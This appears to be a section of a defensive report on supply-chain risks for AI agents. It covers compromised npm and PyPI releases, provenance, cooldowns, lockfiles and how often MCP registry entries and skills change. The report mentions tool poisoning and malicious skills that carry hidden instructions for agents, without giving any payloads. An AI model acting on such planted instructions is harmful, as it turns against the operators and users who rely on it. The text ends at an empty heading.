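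Both sets of figures also leave out every attack that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose attackers publish ten hostile releases a month, and defenders find half of them within a day and the other half after 200 days. A researcher who tracks releases published from today and stops after six months will list 30 attacks, all found within a day, because nobody will have found the other 30 yet. Similarly, a list compiled in December 2026 can't include an attack from that autumn that will take a year to discover.

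The recorded attacks that lasted longest were those where the attacker avoided sudden, obvious changes. The postmark-mcp change lasted about a week, the xz back door about five weeks and the event-stream code about seven. So a median of 3 hours is reasonable for an obvious attack on a popular package that companies scan. It's probably far too short for a little-used MCP server or a skill, where the malicious part may be a sentence of ordinary English.

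### What remains after removal

When a registry deletes a release, copies already on people's computers stay there. Vercel and Microsoft removed the cloned skills that Zenity Labs reported, but users who had installed them had to delete their own copies. Stolen passwords also keep working until their owners change them. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that after the agent-framework attack, Microsoft advised customers to rebuild the affected environments and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

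The attacker may also still be able to publish. The second bad version of agent-framework appeared about two minutes after PyPI had blocked the first. The next day, SafeDep found that the suspicious maintainer account could still publish to agent-framework and five related packages. Four of those five install automatically with agent-framework, which accepts any of their releases below version 2.0. Someone who requested the last clean version of agent-framework, 1.26.0, would therefore still have received whatever the account published next in any of the four. None of the four had a new release at that point, and a complete lockfile would have kept any later release from being installed.

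An attacker can reuse a compromised account weeks later. StepSecurity traced one attack on users of AI coding tools to the same contributor account that attackers had used against PyPI on 19 May 2026. After a bad release is removed, operators therefore also need to know whether the maintainers have regained control of the accounts and changed the credentials. Until they have, any later release from the same publisher is suspect.

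### How many computers does a short attack reach?

Weekly downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims. At a steady rate, keyv's weekly total works out to about 1.5 million downloads every 100 minutes. But a project that allowed ^5.6.0 would not have accepted the hostile version, 6.0.0, and projects with an existing lockfile would have kept their old version. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the malware running in 10 environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories that matched the way it passed on stolen data. Both figures are minimums because the team could see only some of the victims.

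Most of those victims had probably never chosen keyv. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security staff, keyv was usually installed because ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, depends on it through two other packages. The center adds that very few victims had installed any of the affected packages directly. The number of bad releases is uncertain. Likhith counted 2,212 on the day of the attack, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) gave a figure of over 1,300 two days later.

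The agent-framework attack allows a closer estimate. At 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded roughly 160 times in the 39 minutes when one of the bad versions was available. McCarthy, Piper and Read established that the attacker's collection point received at most 50 messages containing stolen data. One computer could have sent several, because the malware ran each time Python started. There were therefore probably a few dozen victims at most, though each may have lost passwords to cloud accounts or to systems that publish software.

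For a single operator, the risk depends on how often the agent installs packages. Suppose an agent reinstalls its packages once a day, at a random time and without a lockfile, and its version ranges allow the bad release. The agent has about a 3% chance of fetching the release if it is available for 39 minutes and about a 7% chance if it is available for 100 minutes. If the release stays up for a week, the agent is certain to fetch it. An operator who waits a few days before installing anything new would avoid most of the short attacks, though the delay is a bigger drawback when updates are urgent.

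Some agents install packages as they work, which gives them many more chances to install a bad release. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports measurements by Bloom Security, which studied agents in dozens of organisations. Not counting transitive dependencies, AI agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and the number could approach 350 on developers' computers.

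### How often do attackers compromise a maintainer?

Calculating a yearly rate of maintainer compromise requires the number of maintainers who were compromised and the number who could have been. Incident reports usually give the number of packages, versions or downloads instead. The keyv attack, for example, could count as one maintainer, more than a dozen organisations, 444 packages or 2,212 versions.

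Roughly 1% of the most influential npm maintainers may have a project taken over each year. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries. According to Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026), the same group had hit more than 170 packages by the end of the day, including some from the model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model output. TanStack, axios, keyv and the September 2025 attack add up to at least four takeovers of widely used npm projects in twelve months. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 391 maintainers in 2018 who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and four out of 391 is about 1%.

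This figure could easily be several times too high or too low. The group of influential maintainers has probably grown since 2018, which would lower the rate, and nobody has checked that all four projects had a maintainer in that group. The count of four leaves out other known attacks and all undetected ones, which would raise the rate. The figure also doesn't apply to ordinary maintainers, since attackers prefer accounts that reach many people.

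Even a low rate of compromise adds up across the 39 maintainers behind an average npm package of 2018. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is about 4%. At 1% each, it is about 32%. Most of these compromises would not harm a particular agent, because the agent would also have to install the bad version while it was available.

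*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 public skills. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, or roughly one in 300. ESET also considered more than 25,000 entries suspicious, some of which may overlap with those it blocked. These figures don't measure how many honest authors lost control of an account, because one attacker can publish hundreds of skills and many of the skills may have been malicious from the start.

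### Do publisher authentication and provenance help?

Registries have responded by making publishing credentials harder to steal. Under trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry which release pipeline may publish a package. The pipeline receives a temporary credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. The registry can also attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and pipeline that produced the release, and anyone can check the signature before installing the package.

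Provenance records help expose a malicious release when a project always publishes them and an attacker can't produce them. The malicious axios releases had none, which Likhith describes as the clearest warning sign. Provenance didn't help with agent-framework because, as SafeDep points out, the last clean release had no record either.

A provenance record identifies where a release came from, but it can't show that the maintainer wanted to publish it. In the keyv attack, the signed record was genuine and correctly named the source code that the pipeline had used, but the attacker had written part of that code. The TanStack malware also had valid records. In June 2026, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from temporary copies of the code, and BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that every trust check had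 passed.

Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Bloom Security discovered that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. A name can pass to a new owner, so somebody who obtained the old name of a trusted repository might have been able to publish without stealing any credentials. Adebayo reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them, but does not describe any takeovers by this method. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom had reported the problem. During those months, a stranger could have published a new version of a package that used the recommended system, and a user checking its signature would not have noticed.

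A stronger defence is to require a person's approval for each release. npm introduced this in May 2026 as staged publishing. The pipeline uploads the new version to a queue, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing, so that the pipeline can queue new versions but not release them. This would probably have stopped the keyv attacker, who controlled the pipeline through GitHub, unless they also had the maintainer's second factor. It would not stop a trusted maintainer who turns hostile, as in the xz case.

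Few operators can count on this protection yet, because maintainers have to switch it on. InfoQ (2026) describes adoption of both staged and trusted publishing as uneven. Some changes will apply to everyone. For example, npm tokens that bypass the second login factor will lose the right to publish directly in January 2027 (*this week in package management*, 2026). Approving each release by hand can also slow down larger teams, so the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, recommends manual publishing mainly for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers.

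Until adoption improves, operators can compare each new release with the project's earlier ones. Agent-framework releases normally had two files and came out with a matching core package. Version 1.26.1 had one file, no matching core package and no matching GitHub release, so a simple automatic comparison could have blocked it. This comparison would have been less reliable for keyv 6.0.0, which had a matching GitHub release and a valid signature. Its warning signs were two unfamiliar files and a new installation step.

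## How late do updates arrive, and does freezing versions help?

Most new releases aren't malicious, and some fix known flaws. An operator who stops updating to avoid malicious releases and the work of checking for them also misses those fixes. How long it makes sense to wait before installing a release depends on how quickly fixes normally arrive and how quickly other people find malware.

Update lag is how long software takes to adopt a new version of a dependency after its release. Researchers also count the releases the software has missed (version lag) and the known flaws that a newer release would fix (vulnerability lag). *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages* (Rahman, Zahan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In April 2013, the web framework express required exactly version 0.6.1 of qs, a small npm library. The maintainers of qs released 0.6.2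 on 2 May, which put express one release behind. The next day, the maintainers of express published a version that used qs 0.6.3, so express had been out of date for one day.

No known flaw affected qs in that week, so its vulnerability lag was zero. The same paper lists a flaw in vite, a tool for building websites. The flaw affected versions 5.0.0 to 5.0.11, and the maintainers fixed it in 5.0.12. On the day of the fix, a project using 5.0.10 was two releases behind and had a vulnerability lag of at least one.

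### Measured delays

Rahman and colleagues studied npm, PyPI and Cargo packages from 2004 to 2023. For each package, they measured how long it had an outdated direct dependency and how long it kept a flawed version after a fix existed.

| Registry | Mean days out of date | Packages measured | Mean days exposed after a fix | Packages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 582 | 1,366,592 | 962 | 219,310 |
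| PyPI | 109 | 128,979 | 436 | 4,930 |
| Cargo | 166 | 9,690 | 366 | 313 |

The exposure averages are higher because they exclude packages that were never exposed. Both kinds of average count days over a dependency's whole life, so they are longer than the delay for a typical update, and abandoned packages raise them further. The two measures correlate at about 0.7, so general lateness is a fair but imperfect sign of exposure to known flaws.

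*Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) reports that packages in the main Java registry took a median of 151 days to update a flawed direct dependency when a fix was already available.

Projects that use an update bot can update much faster. Dependabot, GitHub's bot, looks for new versions and opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) for each one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Most had no waiting period, and in the typical project without one, the median accepted request took only 19 hours. This figure leaves out requests that maintainers ignored or refused, and an older study cited in the paper found that developers accepted only about a third of automated requests. Still, some software adopts new code within a day, while other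 software takes five months to install a security fix.

### From a flaw to a fix down the chain

A flaw usually exists for years before anyone announces it. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,515 known flaws against the dependency trees of about 1.08 million npm packages. The median time from the first vulnerable release was 59 months to a fix and 71 months to publication of the flaw. Maintainers released a fix before publication in 83% of cases, and the median fix came 19 days before publication. About 10% of the flaws were fixed only after publication, and about 7% had no fix.

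A fix for an npm flaw usually exists by the time the flaw is made public, so the remaining delay is in adopting it. Even so, 21.6% of the packages had at least one known flaw somewhere in their dependency trees. Half of the cases came from 23 flaws, because these were in packages that many others use.

Older data from other registries look worse. According to *Chasing the Clock* (2025), an earlier study of PyPI found that 41% of flaws were fixed only after disclosure. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) used data from January 2020 and found that the median flaw affected 30 releases of an npm package and 59 of a package in RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. An operator who goes back two or three versions will therefore rarely escape a flaw.

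Version ranges determine how a fix spreads from there. Suppose an agent's framework needs a client package, and the client needs a web library whose maintainers have just fixed a flaw in version 2.4.2. If the client accepts ^2.4.1, the next fresh installation picks up the fix. If the client requires exactly 2.4.1, its maintainers have to publish a new release first. The framework may also require an exact version of the client, in which case it needs a new release too. As an illustration, if each of these two steps took the Maven median of 151 days, the operator would wait roughly 300 days. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) notes that earlier studies measured separate parts of this process without following the same events from end to end.

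Most npm developers allow some automatic updates. *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used January 2020 data on 112,452 packages to examine how most users of each package specified its version. For 54% of packages, most users chose a range that accepts compatible updates, such as ^2.4.1. For 29% they chose something looser, and for 7% something stricter. The rest had no majority.

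Accepting a range of compatible versions helps only if the fix is released within that range. Zerouali and colleagues found such fixes for 40% of the flaws to which npm and RubyGems packages were exposed through their dependencies, and for 33% of those affecting GitHub projects. The other flaws either had no fix or required a new major version, which can break existing code. Maintainers can help by fixing old versions too, as the vite maintainers did when they released their fix for versions 2, 3, 4 and 5.

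Very loose version ranges remove the lag but allow combinations that nobody had tested when the package was released. Version 2.4.3 of express, from July 2011, accepted any version of qs from 0.0.6 upwards, so anyone who installed it in mid-2024 could have received a qs release almost 13 years newer than express.

### Waiting a few days

Delaying updates leaves an operator exposed to known flaws, but it also gives people time to notice a malicious release before the operator installs it. One compromise is a cooldown, where the installer or update bot skips any version released less than a set number of days ago.

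Support for cooldowns has spread quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, lists five JavaScript package managers that added one within six months, followed by the main Python installers. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of their 1,462 projects had a Dependabot cooldown by the end of April 2026, usually of seven days. Dependabot began waiting three days by default in July, according to the announcement Willison (2026) quotes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this choice on a review of 21 well-known attacks, many of which ended within hours. Tanaka and colleagues note that their data do not show that either three or seven days is the best delay.

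The best delay depends on two risks, which a simple formula can compare. Let m be the number of malicious releases a year that an operator would install by always updating at once, and F(d) the share of them that defenders remove within d days. Let v be the number of security fixes a year and h the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw while its fix is waiting. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

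m × (1 − F(d)) + v × h × d

F is a rough estimate from nine malicious releases with known lifetimes. Six lasted less than a day, the postmark-mcp release about a week, and the xz and event-stream code more than a month. The table's other inputs, m = 0.04, v = 12 and h = 0.01%, are invented. In the table, the postmark-mcp release is assumed to last slightly longer than a seven-day wait.

| Wait | Malicious releases gone by then | From malicious releases | From delayed fixes | Total |
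|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 day | 6 of 9 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 days | 6 of 9 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 7 days | 6 of 9 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 14 days | 7 of 9 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 21 days | 7 of 9 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

In this example, the first day of waiting brings most of the benefit. But the result is sensitive to h. If attackers exploited waiting flaws ten times as often, a three-day wait would bring the total to 4.9%, which is worse than not waiting.

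For this reason, many tools let security fixes through immediately. Dependabot does so once somebody has published an advisory, a public notice of the flaw. The operator then avoids most of the harm in the "delayed fixes" column. Before the advisory, the fix has to wait like any other release, but the wait often ends before the advisory appears. At least half of the npm flaws that Robinson and colleagues studied had a fix 19 days or more before the advisory, so an operator with a seven-day cooldown could still have installed it at least 12 days ahead. The remaining danger is that an attacker reads the changed code and works out the flaw early.

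The table also assumes that the operator installs new versions constantly. An operator who installs once a day, at a random time, would on average install about 0.7 of the six short-lived malicious releases and all three of the long-lived ones. A one-day wait would then prevent only about a fifth of the malicious installations. Cooldowns are most useful for software that installs packages many times a day, such as a build server or an agent that fetches its local MCP servers by name at every launch.

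The nine cases are a small sample of attacks that people eventually noticed. Nesbitt cites a separate count by William Woodruff, an engineer who popularised cooldowns, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. Neither sample includes attacks that are still undetected, so the true F is lower. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant back doors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

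Implementation can also go wrong. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps in an automated build, Nesbitt reports that Dependabot counts the cooldown from the date of the underlying code change. An attacker could therefore publish a change that is 100 days old and pass a seven-day cooldown immediately. Tanaka and colleagues found that maintainers of several projects had set a cooldown for a type of package that didn't support one, and the bot stopped proposing updates.

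### What if everyone waits?

Critics object that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who install a release immediately act as unpaid testers, and everyone else waits for them to get hacked. If everyone waited seven days, a malicious release that only its victims could notice would do its damage a week later.

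Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies use automated scanners to examine new releases as they appear, whether or not anyone else installs them. greg.heffner.live's *patch fast let it bake* reports that one company's scanner flagged the malicious axios release within about six minutes. Scanners also flagged the keyv and agent-framework attacks.

This reply is strong for popular packages with recognisable malware. It is weaker elsewhere because scanners find a malicious package only if they have a detection rule for the signs it shows, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* explains. A user reported the Nx attack, and an engineer found the xz back door. If everyone had waited, both discoveries would probably have come later. The problem is worse for little-used MCP servers and for skills, because scanners are less likely to catch malicious ones.

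The free-rider essay proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold each new release for a few days, show the changes publicly, and let scanners and volunteers examine it before anyone else could install it. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they reach its testing edition. A queue would protect people who never set up a cooldown, or who bypass their own by installing something by hand. It would also warn honest maintainers about releases they had not made. The registry would still need a fast route for urgent fixes and someone to decide what is urgent, and attackers would try to use that route.

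### What pinning and lockfiles guarantee

Pinning goes further than a cooldown, since the version stays the same until somebody changes it. But developers who pin only the packages they chose themselves gain little. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, took a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects and simulated a year of installations, with and without exact versions for all direct dependencies. They counted the links in each dependency tree through which a new release could arrive automatically. In their fitted model, pinning changes this count by a factor of about

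e^(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln n)

where n is the number of packages in the tree. The example agent might rely on anywhere from 56 to 400 packages. Pinning would remove about 17% of the automatic links at 56 packages and less than 2% at 400. Above 498 packages, pinning adds links. If a pinned version clashes with the version that another package needs, npm installs both, and each can bring unpinned dependencies of its own.

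A lockfile avoids this problem by pinning the version of every package in the dependency tree. npm uses only the final application's lockfile and ignores those of its dependencies. The company with the example agent can freeze its own installation, but the framework's maintainers can't pass their tested versions on to it. He and colleagues estimate that if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update, malicious releases would spread almost 30% less. If npm also let them pass on their complete pinned trees, the reduction could reach 75%. Both estimates assume that reviewers work instantly and catch every attack.

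Skills have had no standard lockfile. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, designed one, with precise definitions that make its guarantees easy to examine. It starts from an agent dependency graph, (S, V, D, C, Cap), which contains the skill names S, the available versions V, the dependencies D, the conflicts C and the capabilities Cap that each version needs, such as reading files or using the network. The process then runs as follows:

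1. The operator lists the skills the agent needs and the set of capabilities, A, that it may use.
2. A solver searches for an installation I, a set of skill versions that includes every dependency, has no conflicts, contains at most one version of each skill and needs no capability outside A. Bhardwaj proves that the solver finds such a set whenever one exists.
3. The tool writes a lockfile, (I, H, M), where H holds a SHA-256 hash of each skill's content and M records the settings and the date.
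4. At each later installation, the installer computes the hashes again and stops if one differs from H.
5. The tool also produces a bill of materials, which lists the identity, capabilities, dependencies and known flaws of everything in I. When someone reports a new flaw, the tool follows the graph backwards to find every skill that depends on the flawed one.

Suppose the example agent's skill for proposing repairs uses a second skill to run tests. If the test skill's author edits it, the hash in step 4 no longer matches and the installation stops. If a researcher instead reports a flaw in the test skill, step 5 also marks the repair skill as affected, a connection that a plain list of skills would not show.

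The solver in step 2 always gives the same answer for the same graph, but every newly published version changes the graph. An operator who solves again next week may get a different installation, and only reinstalling from the saved lockfile keeps the old one. The hash check shows that the content hasn't changed, but not that it is safe. If the newest version was malicious when the operator created the lockfile, its hash is in H, and an unchanged copy will pass every later check.

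The capability limit is only as reliable as the analysis that works out what a skill needs. On Bhardwaj's own benchmark of 540 skills, the tool raised no false alarms but missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills, for an F1 score of 96.15%. The scheme also needs version numbers, which Jia and colleagues found in only about a fifth of public skills. For the rest, the solver has no versions to compare, so most of the protection comes from the hashes.

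### What an operator cannot pin

In terms of the evaluated configuration, lockfiles can fix the framework F, the packages D, the skills K and the locally run part of the tools T. Several other parts stay outside the operator's control:

- **Remote services.** Bhardwaj describes a tool called MCPShield that stores hashes of MCP server configurations. If the configuration for a remote server holds only its address, a matching hash shows that the agent still connects to the same place, but the vendor may have replaced the program there.
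- **Hosted models.** An operator can request a dated model version where the provider offers one, but can't verify it with a hash.
- **Live data.** Customer emails, web pages and issue reports change all the time.

The behaviour of local software can also change after its version is frozen. A package may download settings or instructions when it runs, and lockfiles don't cover those downloads.

### The cost of staying on the tested version

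The simulation by He and colleagues also measured the effect of pinning direct dependencies when nobody updates them by hand. Over the year, projects had on average 2.70 dependencies with known flaws when pinned, compared with 2.13 when unpinned, and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies instead of 5.96. The increase in flawed dependencies is modest, partly because the projects had many even without pinning, and more than half of the projects had none either way. The increase was larger for projects with larger dependency trees.

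These counts overstate the immediate danger because many flaws are in code that the application never runs. Zerouali and colleagues cite a study of 200 Java libraries in which 20% of the dependencies with known flaws were not part of the deployed software. But the number of known flaws in an agent with frozen dependencies grows every year. The median npm flaw became public almost six years after the first vulnerable release, so an agent can pass its evaluation with flaws that nobody will announce for years. Attackers will then learn about them at the same time as the operator.

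Freezing versions therefore keeps the running agent in the configuration that was evaluated, at least for the parts an operator can pin, but it does not keep that configuration safe as new flaws become known.

An operator can update one package and leave the rest frozen. Cargo's design for cooldowns, which is still experimental, lets a developer name one package and the exact new version to use. The lockfile records that choice, so evaluators would have one known difference to examine. Developers who pin versions without a routine for such updates tend to end up with what *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) calls stale pins, meaning that their new releases still require an old version of a dependency when a newer one is available.

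Machine-checked proofs about a library have the same limitation. Each proof covers only the exact code that the proof checker examined and a specific property, such as the absence of certain memory errors. It doesn't cover older releases, or newer ones until someone has checked their code.

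## How often do agent tools change after they are published?

Operators can't freeze remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers with a lockfile, so they need to know how often these servers change. The best public record is the official MCP registry, where publishers list both remote servers and packages to install. Each entry has a name, a version number, a description of at most 100 characters, and the packages or remote address. Under the registry's rules, publishers can't edit a published entry. Even correcting a typo requires a new version, so the registry's history shows every change to an entry.

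### Changes within 30 days

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry saved over 88.6 days, between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and 19,099 different servers appeared in at least one copy. For each server in each copy, Bharti computed one hash of the whole entry and another of the description alone. A different hash meant that the publisher had changed something.

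The table shows the share of already listed servers that changed within a given time. The last column gives estimates of the share in the second column from a common but wrong method.

| Period | Any change to the entry | Change to the description | Estimate from the daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% | 35.8% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% | 58.7% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% | 73.1% |

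The 30-day result is the most reliable. It averages 60 overlapping periods, and three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day result is based on nine overlapping periods from when the registry was small.

### Why the daily rate misleads

On a median day, about 1.47% of entries changed. It is tempting to treat this as the chance that any given server changes on any given day. With the unrounded rate, the share of servers that change within 30 days would then be

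1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%

This is three times the share that Bharti measured. The formula would be right if every server had the same chance of changing each day, but the same few servers change repeatedly. As an extreme example, suppose a registry has 100 servers, and one changes every day while the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 26% of the servers will change within 30 days, but only 1% do.

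The real registry is less extreme. At 1.465% a day, 1,000 servers produce about 440 changes in 30 days. If only 119 of the servers change, they average 3.7 changes each. This average is probably a little too high, because the daily rate includes servers that joined after the 30 days began, and new servers change more often.

Recent publication dates can also overstate how often servers change. In July 2026, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old, but many of those servers were new.

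### Which servers change

Bharti observed 18,748 servers often enough to compare them. Of these, 75.2% never changed during the study, 2,183 changed once, and 350 changed ten or more times. The 5% that changed most, about 940 servers, accounted for 61% of all 15,805 changes, an average of about ten each. Some of the servers that never changed were added late and may have changed after the study ended.

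New servers change most often. Bharti followed one group of 5,594 servers from their arrival through their tenth week. The rate of changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth (a server-day is one server observed for one day). The rate of changes to descriptions fell from 3.6 to 0.7.

The likely reason is that publishers find mistakes and gaps when they and their first users try the server, and the registry requires a new version for each correction. Bharti did not test this explanation. If it is right, an operator who waits a couple of months before adopting a new server avoids the period of most frequent updates, and an evaluation done then should stay current for longer.

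Servers rarely leave the registry. Only 133 of those Bharti saw were missing at the end of the study. Far more disappeared briefly, and in 43 of 778 reappearances the server's entry had changed, so an operator who approves servers by name should compare the entry again whenever a missing server returns.

### Rechecking the servers that changed before

Companies that screen the registry for dangerous descriptions could avoid rereading all of it by rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during an initial period, once using 44 days and once using 60, and then checking which servers changed later. The top 5% included 26–29% of the known servers whose entry later changed, but only about 20% of those whose description did. A random 5% would have included about 5% of either group.

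Past changes help to predict whether a particular server will change, but few servers have any. Among servers whose description had changed in the first half of the study, 13.8% changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. In the 44-day test, only 613 of 12,193 known servers had changed their description before, so the ranking had no basis for ordering the other 11,580. At the rates above, about 85 of the 613 would change again, along with about 324 of the 11,580. Rechecking all 613 would therefore find about 21% of the changes, close to the 19.5% that Bharti measured.

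The ranking also can't include servers that haven't arrived yet, which make up about half of the servers whose descriptions later change. When Bharti included them, the 5% budget was enough to find only about 10% of the changed descriptions.

### Hashes and sweeps

Bharti recommends storing a hash of the description with each review, and reviewing the server again whenever the hash changes. At the end of the study, this would have required about 39 reviews a day. A periodic sweep of the whole registry would cover new servers and anything the hashes missed. Sweeping a registry of N servers every C days takes N/C reviews a day.

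The registry has grown since July. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 49,562 entries on 24 October. The table's October estimate of changed descriptions assumes that the rate per server stayed the same.

| Registry | Weekly sweep | 30-day sweep | Changed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, about 19,000 servers | 2,700 a day | 630 a day | 39 a day |
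| October 2026, 49,562 entries | 7,080 a day | 1,650 a day | About 100 a day |

These workloads apply to screening the whole registry. The company with the example agent has only ten servers, so it could check all their entries with ten comparisons a day.

Bharti runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers and so has an interest in the subject. Of 18,543 results the scanner was serving, 747 (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so checking expiry dates alone would have missed nearly all of them. About half were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. It no longer assesses copies more than 24 hours old. Bharti has not released these results, so outsiders can't check the counts.

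Bharti's first count included 34 false alarms because the scanner removed spaces from the ends of each description before hashing it, and the later check did not.

### What publishers change

A changed hash doesn't show what kind of change the publisher made. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses in each pair of consecutive server versions, using the registry's version history up to August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version to compare.

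| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| New description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Every edit to a description counts, even a spelling correction, so the 40.6% figure doesn't measure how many publishers were hiding something.

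The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more for security. An agent that looks up one of these servers by name could start sending its data to another company's machine, and the protocol provides no warning. Kraishan believes that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Moves are uncommon over a short period. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 1,000 remote entries a month after sampling them, 984 still listed the same address, six listed a different one, one listed no address that qualified for the study, and nine were no longer in the registry.

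At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, and three-quarters within a week. Kraishan concludes that a review done at installation may be out of date the same day, but this is too strong for most operators, because the times are measured from publication rather than installation. An operator who installs a server that has been public for months faces a rate of change closer to the slower rates that Bharti measured.

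### Reconciling the two studies

Bharti found that about a quarter of servers had changed, while Kraishan found that just over half had. Most of the gap arises because Kraishan's percentage leaves out servers with only one version, which can't have changed because publishers can't edit an existing version. Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers are 51% of those with several versions but 21% of the whole registry, which is close to Bharti's figure.

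The remaining difference is small and plausibly arises because Bharti counted a change to any field over about three months, whereas Kraishan compared only three fields but over as long as eleven months. For an operator who wants to know how long an established server's entry will stay the same, Bharti's 30-day figure is the better guide, because Bharti started with servers already in the registry and included those that stayed the same.

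### Is frequent change a warning sign?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious weakness compared with servers without them (95% interval 2.56–3.42). An odds ratio differs slightly from a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 8% of servers without silent changes had a serious weakness, about 20% of those with silent changes would.

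This correlation doesn't show that changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of a carelessly run project. The comparison also did not adjust for project size or age, which could explain part of the correlation, since larger and older projects had more weaknesses and may have had more reasons to change.

The scanner also made many mistakes. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 56% real. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of scanned servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of the serious findings involved servers that accepted network connections without proper authentication. Frequent change is therefore a reason to look at a server more closely, but it is weak evidence on its own.

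The scanner found no overt tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description meant to control the model) among 14,353 servers, so the 95% upper limit on the share of poisoned servers is 0.027%. However, the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and counting only those raises the limit to about 0.09%. Overt poisoning still appears to be rare in the official registry, but the scanner would have missed disguised instructions and anything a vendor had added only to its live server.

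### How often skills change

Skills are easier to study because researchers can compare the full text of each version. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, reconstructed the history of 7,959 skill files on GitHub and found that at least 40% had been revised. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted files as unrevised if they could not download the repository in time. Between the first and last versions, 55% of the revised skills had a change to a rule or procedure for the agent to follow.

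As with MCP servers, a small group of skills accounts for much of the activity. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills, excluding those with three or fewer recorded file changes. Even in this more active group, 58.5% had fewer than five revisions after creation, and 4% had more than 20. Most of the heavily revised skills came with scripts or other supporting files. Of all the revisions, 83.1% came within a week of the previous one. The researchers think skill authors respond quickly to early use and then leave the skill alone. A similar explanation is likely for new MCP servers.

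Version numbers are a poor substitute for comparing the files. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked at software engineering skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills. It found that most had only their first version, while one had 72, and that some skills with many versions had been released repeatedly with no real changes.

Changes meant to improve security don't always do so. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 such changes. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell in 15% of cases and rose in 13%. With the other, it fell in 11% and rose in 7%. It stayed the same in the rest. Evaluators therefore have as much reason to test a security revision as any other.

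### Changes the registry does not record

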